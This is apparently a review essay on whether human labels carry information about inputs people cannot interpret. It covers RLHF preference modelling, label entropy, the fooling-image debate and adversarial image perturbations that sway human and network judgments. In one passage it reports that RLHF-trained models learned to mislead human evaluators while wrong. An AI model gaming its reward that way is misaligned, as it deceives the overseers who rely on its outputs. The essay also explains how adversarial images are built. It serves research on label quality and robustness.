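# Are human labels meaningful on inputs humans cannot interpret?

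## What would make a human label meaningful?

Many machine learning systems learn from human labels. A label is one person's answer about one input, such as the name of the thing in a photograph, a score for an essay or a choice between two replies. Usually the person can interpret the input well enough to answer. But suppose a computer blends two handwritten digits into a grey blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and someone must label it as one or the other. Their answer goes into the training data alongside labels for clean images, and nothing in the data marks the difference. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a real attempt to train a digit reader that failed because people answered questions about such images very inconsistently.

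Learning theorists call whoever answers the learner's questions the oracle. The standard example in Settles (2009), *Active Learning Literature Survey*, is a human annotator. A human oracle may give an answer without knowing whether it is right, though the word suggests someone who knows and much of the theory assumes this. The value of such an answer depends on its connection with the intended concept, which is whatever the designer wants the system to learn, such as "is a 5" or "is a helpful answer".

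### Where the labels go

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Engineers train it on labelled inputs, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. The labels are its only source of information about the intended concept. If the labels on images of handwritten digits depend on the thickness of the pen stroke instead of the digit, the classifier will learn to sort by thickness, and it will score well on any test labelled the same way.

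An adversarial example is an input that someone has built or altered to make a trained system go wrong. The US standards agency NIST classes these as evasion attacks, and SecurityWeek reports its example of an attacker creating lane markings to confuse autonomous vehicles. Some adversarial examples look ordinary to people. Others, called fooling images, seem meaningless to people, but a network confidently assigns them to a familiar category. Such inputs are off-distribution, which means they are unlike those from which the labeller or the model learned the concept. One obvious repair is to train the model on correct labels from people, but this works only if people have correct labels to give.

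Chatbots depend on a different form of label. No programmer can write a rule for which reply is more helpful, so developers collect human choices and use them in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this method, known as RLHF, in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which gives any output a single score. Finally, the language model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores.

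The reward model interprets each comparison through a formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives in its usual form:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two replies, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

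Every recorded choice therefore counts as evidence about quality, and the formula has no term for a labeller who could not tell which output was better. If people effectively choose at random between two unreadable outputs, a single answer will push the scores apart in favour of whichever one was chosen, while many answers will pull the scores together, as they would for two equally good replies.

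Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that this procedure assumes that each person has a preference about the output, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the true signal when people disagree. They accept that these assumptions plausibly hold for comparisons with a clear difference in quality, but doubt them for unfamiliar and value-laden material.

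Developers now train models on automatic checks of correctness as well as human preferences, and they use AI feedback for many comparisons that people once made. But Lambert reports that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people remain essential for establishing ground truth and at the frontier of what models can do. That frontier is also where labellers are most likely to see outputs they cannot judge.

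### Four ways an input can defeat a labeller

Some inputs, such as television static, a fooling image or a page of random characters, are unrecognisable, so the labeller has no basis for choosing a label. Settles notes that a learning program that composes its own questions can produce images with no recognisable symbols, and expects that the same approach could produce gibberish in language.

The blur between a 5 and a 7 causes trouble for nearly the opposite reason, since the labeller sees some of each digit. Cases that fall between two categories also occur without machines. Angluin and colleagues point to studies in cognitive psychology in which people are typically quite inconsistent about a concept's exact boundary.

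A labeller can read some outputs without being able to check them, such as a program with a subtle bug or a summary of a document the labeller has had no time to open. These outputs are right or wrong as a matter of fact, but the labeller lacks the means to find out which. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments in which training on an imperfect reward led models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell.

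In the remaining cases, there is no settled way to apply the concept itself. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and asks which is better. More time or expertise would not reveal a right answer like the one to "who is the president of the United States?". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating can be correct, as when the toxicity of a remark depends on the cultural context. They also show how a forced choice, where raters must pick one answer, hides the problem. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable has to choose one, and the label then looks the same as one from a rater who finds only that answer reasonable.

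*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where the instructions do not contain enough information to determine the label, from impossibility, where the data do not. The distinction matters because rewriting the instructions fixes ambiguity but not impossibility. A program that the labeller cannot check fits neither description well, because the code contains the information needed to label it and a more expert labeller could extract it.

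The cases also overlap. If a person wrote a 7 and a scanner smeared it, the image still has a correct label, though the labeller cannot recover it. But nobody wrote the image a program makes by averaging the pixels of two digits, so it is unclear what would make "7" the right label.

### How much an answer can tell

Information theory gives a way to put a number on a label. Let C be the true value of the concept for an input and Y the label that the person gives. The information in the answer is

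I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

where H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a foregone conclusion has none. H(Y) is how unpredictable the labels are to someone who knows nothing about the input. H(Y|C) is how unpredictable they remain to someone who already knows the true value. The difference is the part of the variation in the labels that the concept accounts for, and it equals the average amount by which a label reduces uncertainty about the concept.

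If the true answer to a yes/no question is "yes" for half the inputs and the labeller errs equally often in both directions, H(Y) is one bit. For a labeller who is right 74% of the time, H(Y|C) is −0.74 log₂ 0.74 − 0.26 log₂ 0.26, or about 0.83 bits, which leaves about 0.17 bits of information. The table repeats this calculation for other accuracies. Its last column gives the share of inputs on which two labellers with the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were independent.

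| Accuracy | H(Y\|C), bits | Information, bits | Agreement between two labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 82% |
| 74% | 0.83 | 0.17 | 62% |
| 60% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 52% |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 100% |

As a labeller's accuracy falls, the information in each label falls much faster. An accuracy of 74% is almost halfway from guessing (50%) to perfection, but a label at that accuracy carries only about a sixth of the information in a perfect labeller's. Pooling labels helps if the labellers' mistakes are independent. For example, the majority among five people who are each right 74% of the time is right about 89% of the time. At 60% accuracy, it takes at least 35 answers for the information to add up to one bit, and at 50% no number of answers is enough.

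Each answer in the bottom row carries a full bit even though the labeller is always wrong, because anyone who knows the truth can predict the answer perfectly, so H(Y|C) is zero. A learner who knows the labels are reversed can flip them all to get the right answers. To discover the reversal, the learner must know the true value of at least some inputs from another source.

Labels can be accurate but uninformative when one answer is much more common than the other. If 90% of outputs are harmless and a labeller calls every output harmless, the labels are 90% accurate but carry no information, because they never vary.

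The formula assumes that C has a value. C may have no value for the goldfish poems, or for a blur that a program made by averaging two digits. If so, the information an answer gives about the concept is undefined, not zero. The answer may still give information about something else, such as what most people would say.

### Agreement without information

In practice, the true value is usually unavailable, so teams tend to check whether annotators agree. Harvey and colleagues argue that this confuses reliability with validity. Reliability is whether the same question gets the same answer again, from the same person or from others. Validity is whether the answer depends on the intended concept and not on something else. Annotators can agree with one another while all misreading the concept in the same way. Most teams also measure only part of reliability. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in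 which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported whether annotators agreed with their own earlier answers.

Two evaluators can agree on every label even when their labels are unrelated to correctness. In an invented example, they label each of 100 answers correct or wrong. Half the answers are correct and half are fluent, and fluency is independent of correctness, so there are 25 answers of each combination. Both evaluators judge only by fluency, so they both label the 50 fluent answers correct and the 50 clumsy ones wrong.

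Each evaluator marks fluent answers correct and clumsy ones wrong, so each is right about the 25 answers that are fluent and correct and the 25 that are clumsy and wrong, or 50 out of 100. Knowing whether an answer is correct does not help predict their label, so the entropy of the label given correctness, H(Y|C), is still one bit. Their labels carry no information about correctness, only a full bit about fluency. Adding more evaluators of the same kind would produce more agreement but no information about correctness. Two independent labellers at 74% accuracy would agree on only about 62 of the 100 answers, so a team that hired by agreement would reject them.

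*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes that people's scores on separate scales tend to rise and fall together, which suggests that they have difficulty telling fluency from adequacy (roughly, whether a text conveys the right content). *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested a related confusion. The researchers used instructions hidden from the annotators to make language models answer more assertively or more cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. For comparison, the researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. The researchers' own labels could also be wrong, but random carelessness does not easily explain a gap that widens with the tone of the text. Labels like the crowdworkers' probably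 reflect partly the facts and partly the tone.

A case closer to the invented one comes from *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026), which reanalysed ratings of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Both panels' average scores were reliable, at about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the correlation between the two panels was at most 0.07 on any of the four qualities. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the article being summarised and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, whereas the experts' scores differed between systems.

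Both panels would have passed a check on reliability alone, but they cannot both have been good measures of the same thing. Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right. The panels differed in procedure as well as in people, because the experts saw one another's first scores before giving their final ones.

### What an answer may be

When someone answers a question about an input that made no sense to them, we need evidence to distinguish three possibilities. The first is that the answer is noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who had rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Survey researchers have long called such answers from people without an opinion "non-attitudes". Asking the question again often exposes this noise.

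An annotator's answer may instead reflect something else, such as the tone of a text or a different reading of the question. Asking again will not reveal this, because an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look consistent, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. Detecting the substitution requires cases where the intended concept and the suspected substitute would lead to different labels, like the fluent wrong answers and clumsy correct ones above.

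The answer may instead be a signal about the concept, though possibly a weak one. A person who is right 60% of the time about images that look like static will sincerely say they were guessing, and we can only show otherwise by checking many of their answers against known correct ones.

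## Do people see what a network sees in nonsense images?

Fooling images look meaningless to people, but a network has given each one a label, so researchers can check people's answers against it. If people pick that label more often than they would by guessing, their answers must depend on something in the image. Two groups of psychologists have disagreed since 2019 about how often this happens and why.

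### How to make a fooling image

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated their images with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise a score, in this case a trained network's confidence. One network, AlexNet, classified pictures into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. Another, LeNet, classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection.

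For every category, the algorithm stores the image that has received the highest confidence so far. It picks a stored image at random, changes a copy and passes the copy to the network. The copy replaces the stored image in any category where the network gives it higher confidence, without anyone looking at the images.

The researchers represented images in two ways. In direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start at random and change independently, so the images look like television static. In indirect encoding, the algorithm evolves a formula that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. A change to the formula alters many pixels at once, which produces stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

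Both encodings fooled the digit reader easily, with a median confidence of 99.99% after 200 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was only about 22%, although images for 45 categories reached at least 99%. With indirect encoding, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier only learns boundaries between categories. The region on the "starfish" side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that real photographs of starfish occupy, and an image deep inside that region gets high confidence even if it resembles no photograph. The search therefore only has to produce features that distinguish starfish from the other categories. For example, the evolved "starfish" image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" image has red stitching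 on white.

The paper described such images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but noted that some make sense to a person who knows the label. The researchers had not tested this on people.

### Eight experiments with people

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can predict a network's labels for such images. They recruited 200 people online for each experiment (400 for one) and told most of them about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers. The participants guessed the machine's answer for each image.

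The first experiment used 48 indirectly encoded images. Participants saw two labels under each image, the network's label and a foil, which was a wrong label drawn at random from those of the other 47 images. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A participant could pick the network's label by noticing only colour. In Zhou and Firestone's example, the network labelled a golden blob "bagel", and someone might choose that over "pinwheel" merely because bagels are golden. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which the alternative was the network's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". Most participants still favoured the first choice, and the researchers concluded that people can appreciate "deeper features" of the images.

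Next, the researchers offered all 48 labels at once, and 88% of participants beat chance. Another group saw the same images and labels but heard nothing about a machine. They were asked only "What is this?", and 90% of them beat chance. This version is the closest to ordinary labelling, and its similar result suggests that guessing the machine's answer took no special skill. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post that reworked the public data, points out that in all the versions participants may have been naming what each image looked like to them.

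For the static images, the researchers reversed the task. Participants saw eight images with one label and five real photographs of that category, and picked the image that matched best. The last three experiments used altered pictures of recognisable things: digits with changed pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with a misleading surface texture.

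The table shows Zhou and Firestone's count of participants who beat chance, along with the mean agreement. Most of the agreement figures come from a reanalysis, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020). The last column applies a standard correction for guessing, (agreement − chance) ÷ (100% − chance). It gives the share of answers that would have to come from knowing the network's label if all the others were blind guesses.

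| Task | Participants who beat chance | Mean agreement | Chance | Agreement beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, one random foil | 98% | 74% | 50% | 48% |
| Fooling images, network's second choice as foil | 91% | 62% | 50% | 23% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| Static images, choice of eight | 81% | 29% | 12.5% | 19% |
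| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16% | 11% | 6% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, one foil | 87% | 73% | 50% | 47% |
| Objects with a misleading texture, one foil | 83% | 60% | 50% | 19% |

### How the scoring rule changes the result

Nearly nine in ten participants beat chance when choosing from 48 labels, but they matched the network on only about five of the 48 images. Random guessing would produce one match on average, so the original scoring counted anyone with two or more matches, and half of those with exactly one, as agreeing with the network.

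Dujmović and colleagues worked out how blindfolded participants would do under this rule. The probability that a blind guesser makes k matches in 48 trials is

P(k) = C(48, k) × (1/48)ᵏ × (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials match. About 36% of guessers would make no match, 37% would make one and 26% would make two or more. Adding half of the 37% to the 26% gives 45% of blindfolded people "agreeing" with the network. Of the 335 real participants in the two versions with 48 labels, none matched the network on a majority of trials.

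Firestone defended the original measure when he reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues for the journal *eLife*, which published his comments and their replies. He compared the measure to a test of the claim that a diet is "totally" ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the claim is false, even if most of them lose very little. He also noted that 88% is far above the 45% that blind guessing would produce.

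He is right that the data rule out blind guessing. But anyone who wants to use the answers as labels also needs to know how often they match, which can't be worked out from the number of participants.

The blog post applied a stricter rule, which counts a participant as agreeing with the network only if their own score is statistically distinguishable from chance. The share of participants in agreement then drops from 98% to 81% with one random foil, from 88% to 47% with 48 labels, and from 81% to 8% with the static images. The last drop is partly due to the small number of trials, because each person matched only eight static images and needed at least four correct, where guessing gives one on average. The stricter rule can miss people who had a weak but real ability, so it errs in the opposite direction from the original scoring.

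Agreement with the network also varied widely between images, which averages don't show. One evolved "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, and people labelled it as one. A "computer keyboard" had rows of rectangles, and agreement was moderate. When people chose among 48 labels, Dujmović and colleagues found agreement at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images, and for about three quarters of the images the most popular human answer was not the network's label. Zhou and Firestone had reported that the network's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the images, where chance would give about 10%. These findings are compatible because people often found the network's label plausible but usually found another label more so.

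### Changing the options

Corrected for guessing, agreement on the same 48 images fell from 48% with two labels to 8% with 48 labels. This is puzzling, because people who had recognised a bagel should have found the word "bagel" in the longer list too. The effort of searching may explain some of the drop, since Firestone observed that participants often answered within seconds, too fast to have read every label.

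Dujmović and colleagues ran an experiment that rules out this explanation. They took ten of the images and offered four labels with each, the network's own label and three foils. For one group of 100 people, they drew the foils at random from the labels of the original set. For another 100, they chose foils that shared a visible feature with the image. For example, one image contains a fluorescent orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano" with over 99% confidence. Its foils were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have a similar glow.

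Participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the foils (the wrong labels) were random and 28.5% of the time when they were look-alikes, compared with 25% by chance. After correction for guessing, agreement fell from 33% to 5%. Both groups saw the same images and the same number of labels, so the effort of reading cannot explain the drop. The participants apparently saw something orange and glowing and ruled out the labels that did not fit.

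Firestone objected that the design was nearly circular, because the researchers chose foils that seemed to them, as humans, to fit the images, and then found that other humans agreed. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged this risk and did not claim that agreement would be near chance with all 1,000 labels. They had also avoided foils related in meaning to the network's label, such as "acoustic guitar" for "electric guitar". The objection limits what the 28.5% figure can show by itself, but the contrast between the groups still holds, because few people who had recognised a volcano would choose "table lamp".

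Zhou and Firestone tried to rule out this kind of elimination with a test that used the network's second choice. But the network assigned nearly all its confidence to its first choice, so the second choice was not necessarily the label people would find hardest to reject.

### Changing the images

If people and the network shared an idea of what a tile roof looks like, people should recognize a tile roof about equally well in any image that the network confidently labels "tile roof". Dujmović and colleagues could test this because Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each category. At first, Dujmović and colleagues picked the best and worst examples themselves. After reviewers objected, they asked 100 people to choose the images most and least like each category, then showed the chosen images to 200 others with random foils.

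Agreement was well above chance for the most-like images and significantly below chance for the least-like ones, although the network was equally confident about both. One "tile roof" image had scored 75% in the earlier experiment, but a different one scored about 17%, where chance was 25%. Agreement below chance suggests that participants were avoiding the network's label, presumably because the image looked more like another option.

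Firestone replied that he and Zhou had predicted such a mixture, and that anyone who looks for undecipherable images will find some. This is a fair point about average agreement, which depends on who selects the images. But it also means that the network's confidence does not predict whether people will agree with its label.

Agreement with the network also depended on how the images were made. In a further experiment, 198 people chose from ten fixed labels, so chance agreement was 10%. Agreement was about 26% on images evolved to fool AlexNet, but only 13.5% on indirectly encoded digits and 10.4% on directly encoded ones. Dujmović and colleagues attributed the small excess on digits to a preference for answering "0" and "1". This explanation does not quite work, because each digit was the network's label for one image in ten, so a person who always answered "0" would score exactly 10%. The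 excess may reflect real cues, since Nguyen and colleagues had noticed that the evolved 1s tended to contain vertical bars.

Even when people have to choose a label, they may give a default answer. The blog post found that participants in Zhou and Firestone's experiment with altered digits mostly answered "8", whatever the network's label was.

People most clearly failed to agree with a network on newly made static. Dujmović and colleagues started with random pixels and repeatedly adjusted them in the direction that raised the network's confidence, until it passed 99%. Participants saw three of these images beside five photographs of the target category and picked which of the three contained such an object. Their agreement with the network was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image.

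Zhou and Firestone's participants had scored 29% on static, where chance was 12.5%, but those images came from the evolutionary algorithm and often contained a small central blob. Accuracy also rose over the eight trials. Zhou and Firestone took this as a sign that practice helps, whereas the blog post suggests that participants were ruling out images they had already used. Ruling out images cannot explain the whole result, since someone who paired eight images with eight labels at random would still get only one right on average, or 12.5%. But it could have amplified a weak ability to match the blobs.

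Finally, the researchers tested whether the disagreement was peculiar to a single network. They selected 20 images to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. This time, they chose the look-alike foils using labels that 20 other people had suggested for each image, so the result depends less on the researchers' own judgment. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the foils were random, and slightly less often than chance when the foils were look-alikes. They agreed with one another more than with the networks.

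### What the two sides still dispute

Part of the disagreement is over what Zhou and Firestone claimed. In his review, Firestone described their conclusion as the modest one that the images are not "totally unrecognizable" and that human intuition is a better guide to a network's mistakes than people had assumed. He reported that Nguyen himself now thought the phrase "might have been an overstatement". Dujmović and colleagues replied that the original paper had said only that it is possible to make such images, which remains true. They also pointed to stronger wording in Zhou and Firestone's paper, including "surprisingly universal agreement" and the remark about deeper features.

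Both sides find that people agree with the network more often than chance in all eight of the original experiments, so there is little left to dispute about the modest claim. The evidence on deeper features favours Dujmović and colleagues, because agreement nearly vanished once the foils shared the images' obvious colours and shapes.

They also disagree about why people fail on static. Firestone suggests that human eyes may be unable to pick up the fine patterns that the network uses, in which case the failure would reveal little about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues answer that many other attacks rely on changes that people can see but ignore, such as colour or pose. The disagreement matters for theories of vision but less for labelling, because people's labels will not depend on a pattern whether they cannot see it or ignore it.

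Firestone later developed his position in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), which considers when a difference in behaviour reflects a difference in underlying ability and when it is only superficial. A review, *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* (2021), summarises his conditions for a fair comparison: limiting machines like humans, limiting humans like machines, and fitting the task to whichever is performing it. Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, add that people often cannot report everything they perceive, so direct questions can misjudge how much human and machine perception overlap. Their case study is adversarial speech (synthetic audio commands).

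If they are right, people may get something from an input even when they answer one question about it at chance level, and a more sensitive question might let researchers detect it. A developer who asks only the direct question would still collect uninformative labels.

### What these answers are worth as labels

The same person might label the same orange curve "volcano" when the alternatives are a penguin and a baseball, but "table lamp" when that is also an option. With alternatives chosen at random, many images would be labeled "volcano" only because the other options fit worse. A learner would need the options each person had, as well as the chosen label, to interpret such data.

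People's agreement with the network also doesn't make its label correct. The 74% agreement with one random foil gives about 0.17 bits of information per answer about which label the network chose, not about what the image shows. Apart from a few cases like the chainlink fence, the fooling images seem to show none of the 1,000 objects. If so, the correct answer to "is this a volcano?" is "no" for every one of them, and we don't need people's answers to know that. Using those answers as training labels would teach the next network to repeat the first one's mistakes.

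*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) makes the related point that being able to anticipate a network's answer is very different from being fooled by the same pattern. Most of Zhou and Firestone's participants were explicitly trying to anticipate an answer. Even those asked "What is this?" had to pick one of 48 objects, with no option to answer "nothing".

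Zhou and Firestone acknowledge that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and they suggest that many fooling images resemble bagels or pinwheels in this weaker sense. The participants and the network could only choose the best label available, so their answers could not show this difference.

In a 2019 conference paper, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, Dujmović and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. The ratings were far below the network's 99.6% for every type of image.

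Another remedy is to let people decline to answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test in which participants see a degraded image above ten category buttons and a separate "Cannot tell" button. The paper argues that without that button, a lucky guess would look the same as recognition once most of the information in the image is gone. Survey researchers have studied for decades how people use "don't know" options.

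Nguyen and colleagues had tried adding a "nothing" option for the network itself. They put fooling images into an extra category, retrained the network and evolved new images to fool it. The digit network was still as easy to fool after 15 rounds, but the ImageNet network's median confidence in the new fooling images fell from 88% to 12%.

But the improved network also put 45 of 70 images from the website Picbreeder into the extra category, even though people could recognise these pictures. Visitors to the site breed pictures with the same kind of formula by selecting the ones they like. The network had apparently learned to detect the style of the formula rather than to recognise when an image shows nothing. The researchers had assigned the extra label according to how each image was made, without asking anyone what it looked like. A person with a "nothing" button could have separated the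 chainlink fence from the patterns that resemble no object.

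## How do people judge images that models have altered or generated?

A fooling image has no label until a network assigns one. Researchers who start from an ordinary photograph already have a label, so they can measure how people's answers depart from it as the picture changes.

### How labels decay as a picture gets worse

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) degraded photographs in twelve ways, including blur, low contrast, rotation and several kinds of noise. Observers in a laboratory saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask meant to limit further visual processing. They had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or truck, and were told to guess when unsure, so someone who saw nothing would be right 6.25% of the time. Each experiment had only three to six observers, but the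 experiments totaled 82,880 trials.

Average accuracy fell gradually as the distortions grew stronger. People were more accurate than the three networks on most distortions, and by a larger margin on blur and uniform noise. As the pictures got worse, people still used all 16 categories about equally often, but one network labeled nearly every very noisy picture a bottle.

This difference matters to anyone who pools labels. Suppose observers are right only 20% of the time and their errors are spread evenly over the other 15 categories. A single answer gives about 0.15 bits of information about the true category, out of a possible four. But among 50 such answers about one picture, the true category would get about ten votes and each of the others about three, so the most common answer would usually be correct. Pooling doesn't help if labellers answer "bottle" for every picture, because their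 answers contain no information about the true category.

The calculation assumes that people have the same 20% chance on every picture. The average would also be 20% if they nearly always recognised a few pictures and guessed at the rest, where voting would not help.

*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes an experiment from *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision* (2016), in which Ullman, Assif and colleagues cropped a photograph or lowered its resolution step by step until more than half of their participants failed to identify the object. Near that limit, one further reduction made recognition drop sharply. The researchers measured this drop as a "recognition gap", which is the share of people who recognised the smallest recognisable version minus the share who recognised the largest unrecognisable one. The gap averaged 0.71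 for people, equivalent to a fall from 90% to about 20%.

Recognition can therefore decline gradually across a collection but suddenly for a single picture. Noise may not make recognition collapse as abruptly as cropping does, because a crop can remove the one feature that identifies an object, while noise weakens all the features at once. But a labelling team cannot tell from average accuracy which pictures still have usable labels.

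On the same crops, the computer vision algorithms of the time had a gap of only 0.14, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision relies on features those algorithms lacked. The comparison is uneven because the researchers chose the crops by finding where people failed, and a machine might fail on different ones. Another team later used a machine to search for such crops, and only some of those it found met the original definition.

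Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on degraded pictures, using the labels of the original photographs. Each network was much more accurate than people on the kind of distortion it had trained on, so the pictures must still have contained information about the category that people could not extract from a brief look. When a clean original exists, its label is a better training signal than a person's guess about the degraded copy.

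In that study, a network trained on every distortion except one kind of noise scored only 11% to 14% on that kind, while a specialised network scored above 70%. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* describes a 2021 test of 52 networks, with more than 85,000 human trials. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that the gap between networks and people has narrowed as networks and their training sets have grown, and that machines now surpass people on some kinds of noise. Machines still make systematically different errors from people.

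### Alterations aimed at a network

Keeping an image's original label is safe only if the alteration has not made it a picture of something else. Blur and noise rarely do that. But an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects a network's output and change all the pixels slightly to push that output towards a chosen category. Three groups of researchers have tested whether such alterations also change people's answers.

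Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures to fool ten networks at once, because an alteration that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also put a filter in front of the networks to imitate the blur of human peripheral vision. In the main comparison, they changed no colour value by more than 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of masks. They then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

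Any alteration might cause mistakes, so the researchers also tested the same alterations flipped upside down, which preserves their strength and texture but breaks their match with the picture underneath. People made more errors with the unflipped alterations. Veerabadran and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, describe an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and report an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points.

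In another condition, both answer options were wrong, and the researchers could change colour values by up to 40 steps. For example, participants sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog". Participants chose the targeted category more often than chance in all three groups of pictures (pets, vegetables, and spiders and snakes), so their labels depended on the image even though every label was wrong. The bias was significant in quick answers but not in the slowest third.

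Elsayed and colleagues argued that their alterations fooled people without changing what the pictures showed, because someone with unlimited time would generally still see the original animal. A later test only partly supports this. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, their error rate was 13.5% with the aimed alterations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the original effect may have come from alterations that hid important parts of the animal.

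Their main experiments used much smaller alterations and no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and picked the one that looked more like a given category. In the most demanding version, the photograph belonged to neither of the targeted categories. A participant might see two pictures of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and have to pick the more cat-like one. In other blocks, participants had to pick the more truck-like one. People chose differently between the same pictures depending on the question, so they were not just picking the sharper or less distorted one.

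When the alterations changed colour values by at most two steps out of 255, people gave the answer the alterations favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. A network that wasn't used to make the alterations gave that answer on 85.3%. Across all the sizes tested, up to 16 steps, people's bias was between 5 and 7 percentage points. The researchers could detect such a small effect because about 390 people took part.

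At 52%, each answer carries about 0.001 bits of information about which way the researchers altered the picture. Even if every picture had the same small effect on everyone, a majority vote would need about 1,700 independent answers to be right 95% of the time, so the bias is real but almost useless as a source of labels. The bias also depends on the question. Participants made relatively few errors when they had to classify single altered pictures, even with alterations of 16 steps. This supports Firestone's argument that a direct question can miss something people perceive.

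Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained far larger effects by using an adversarially trained network. Developers train such a network by repeatedly altering the training pictures to fool it and teaching it to give the original labels anyway. This makes the network harder to fool, and the alterations that still succeed often look meaningful to people.

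Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds without a mask, then chose among nine animal categories, so chance was about 11%. The researchers measured the distance between the original and altered pictures as the square root of the summed squared differences in colour values. They limited this distance to 30, whereas two typical photographs are about 130 apart. If an alteration of that size were spread evenly, each colour value would change by about 20 steps out of 255, which is between the largest alterations in Veerabadran and colleagues' main experiments and those of Elsayed and colleagues.

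When images were altered only to move the network away from the original category, about 90% of people's answers moved away too. When the alterations targeted a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time. Alterations of the same size didn't have this targeted effect if they came from an ordinary network or if the researchers blended in a photograph of the new animal. Viewing times of up to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people left the original category. The results therefore depend more on which features the alteration changes than on its size or how briefly people see the image.

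When people choose the targeted category 60% of the time from nine options, their answers provide at least one bit of information about the target per answer, hundreds of times more than in the 52% result. As with fooling images, that does not make the target the right label.

When the method started from random noise instead of a photograph, people still chose the targeted animal 70% of the time. Dujmović and colleagues had found only chance agreement for noise optimised against an ordinary network. The tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that people can label an image consistently even when it did not start from a photograph, if the network that shaped it uses features that people use. The 70% figure overstates how well people recognised the animals, because someone who saw only a vague hint of legs still had to choose one of nine animals. Gaziv and colleagues also note that the pictures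 made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories.

### Images that separate people from networks

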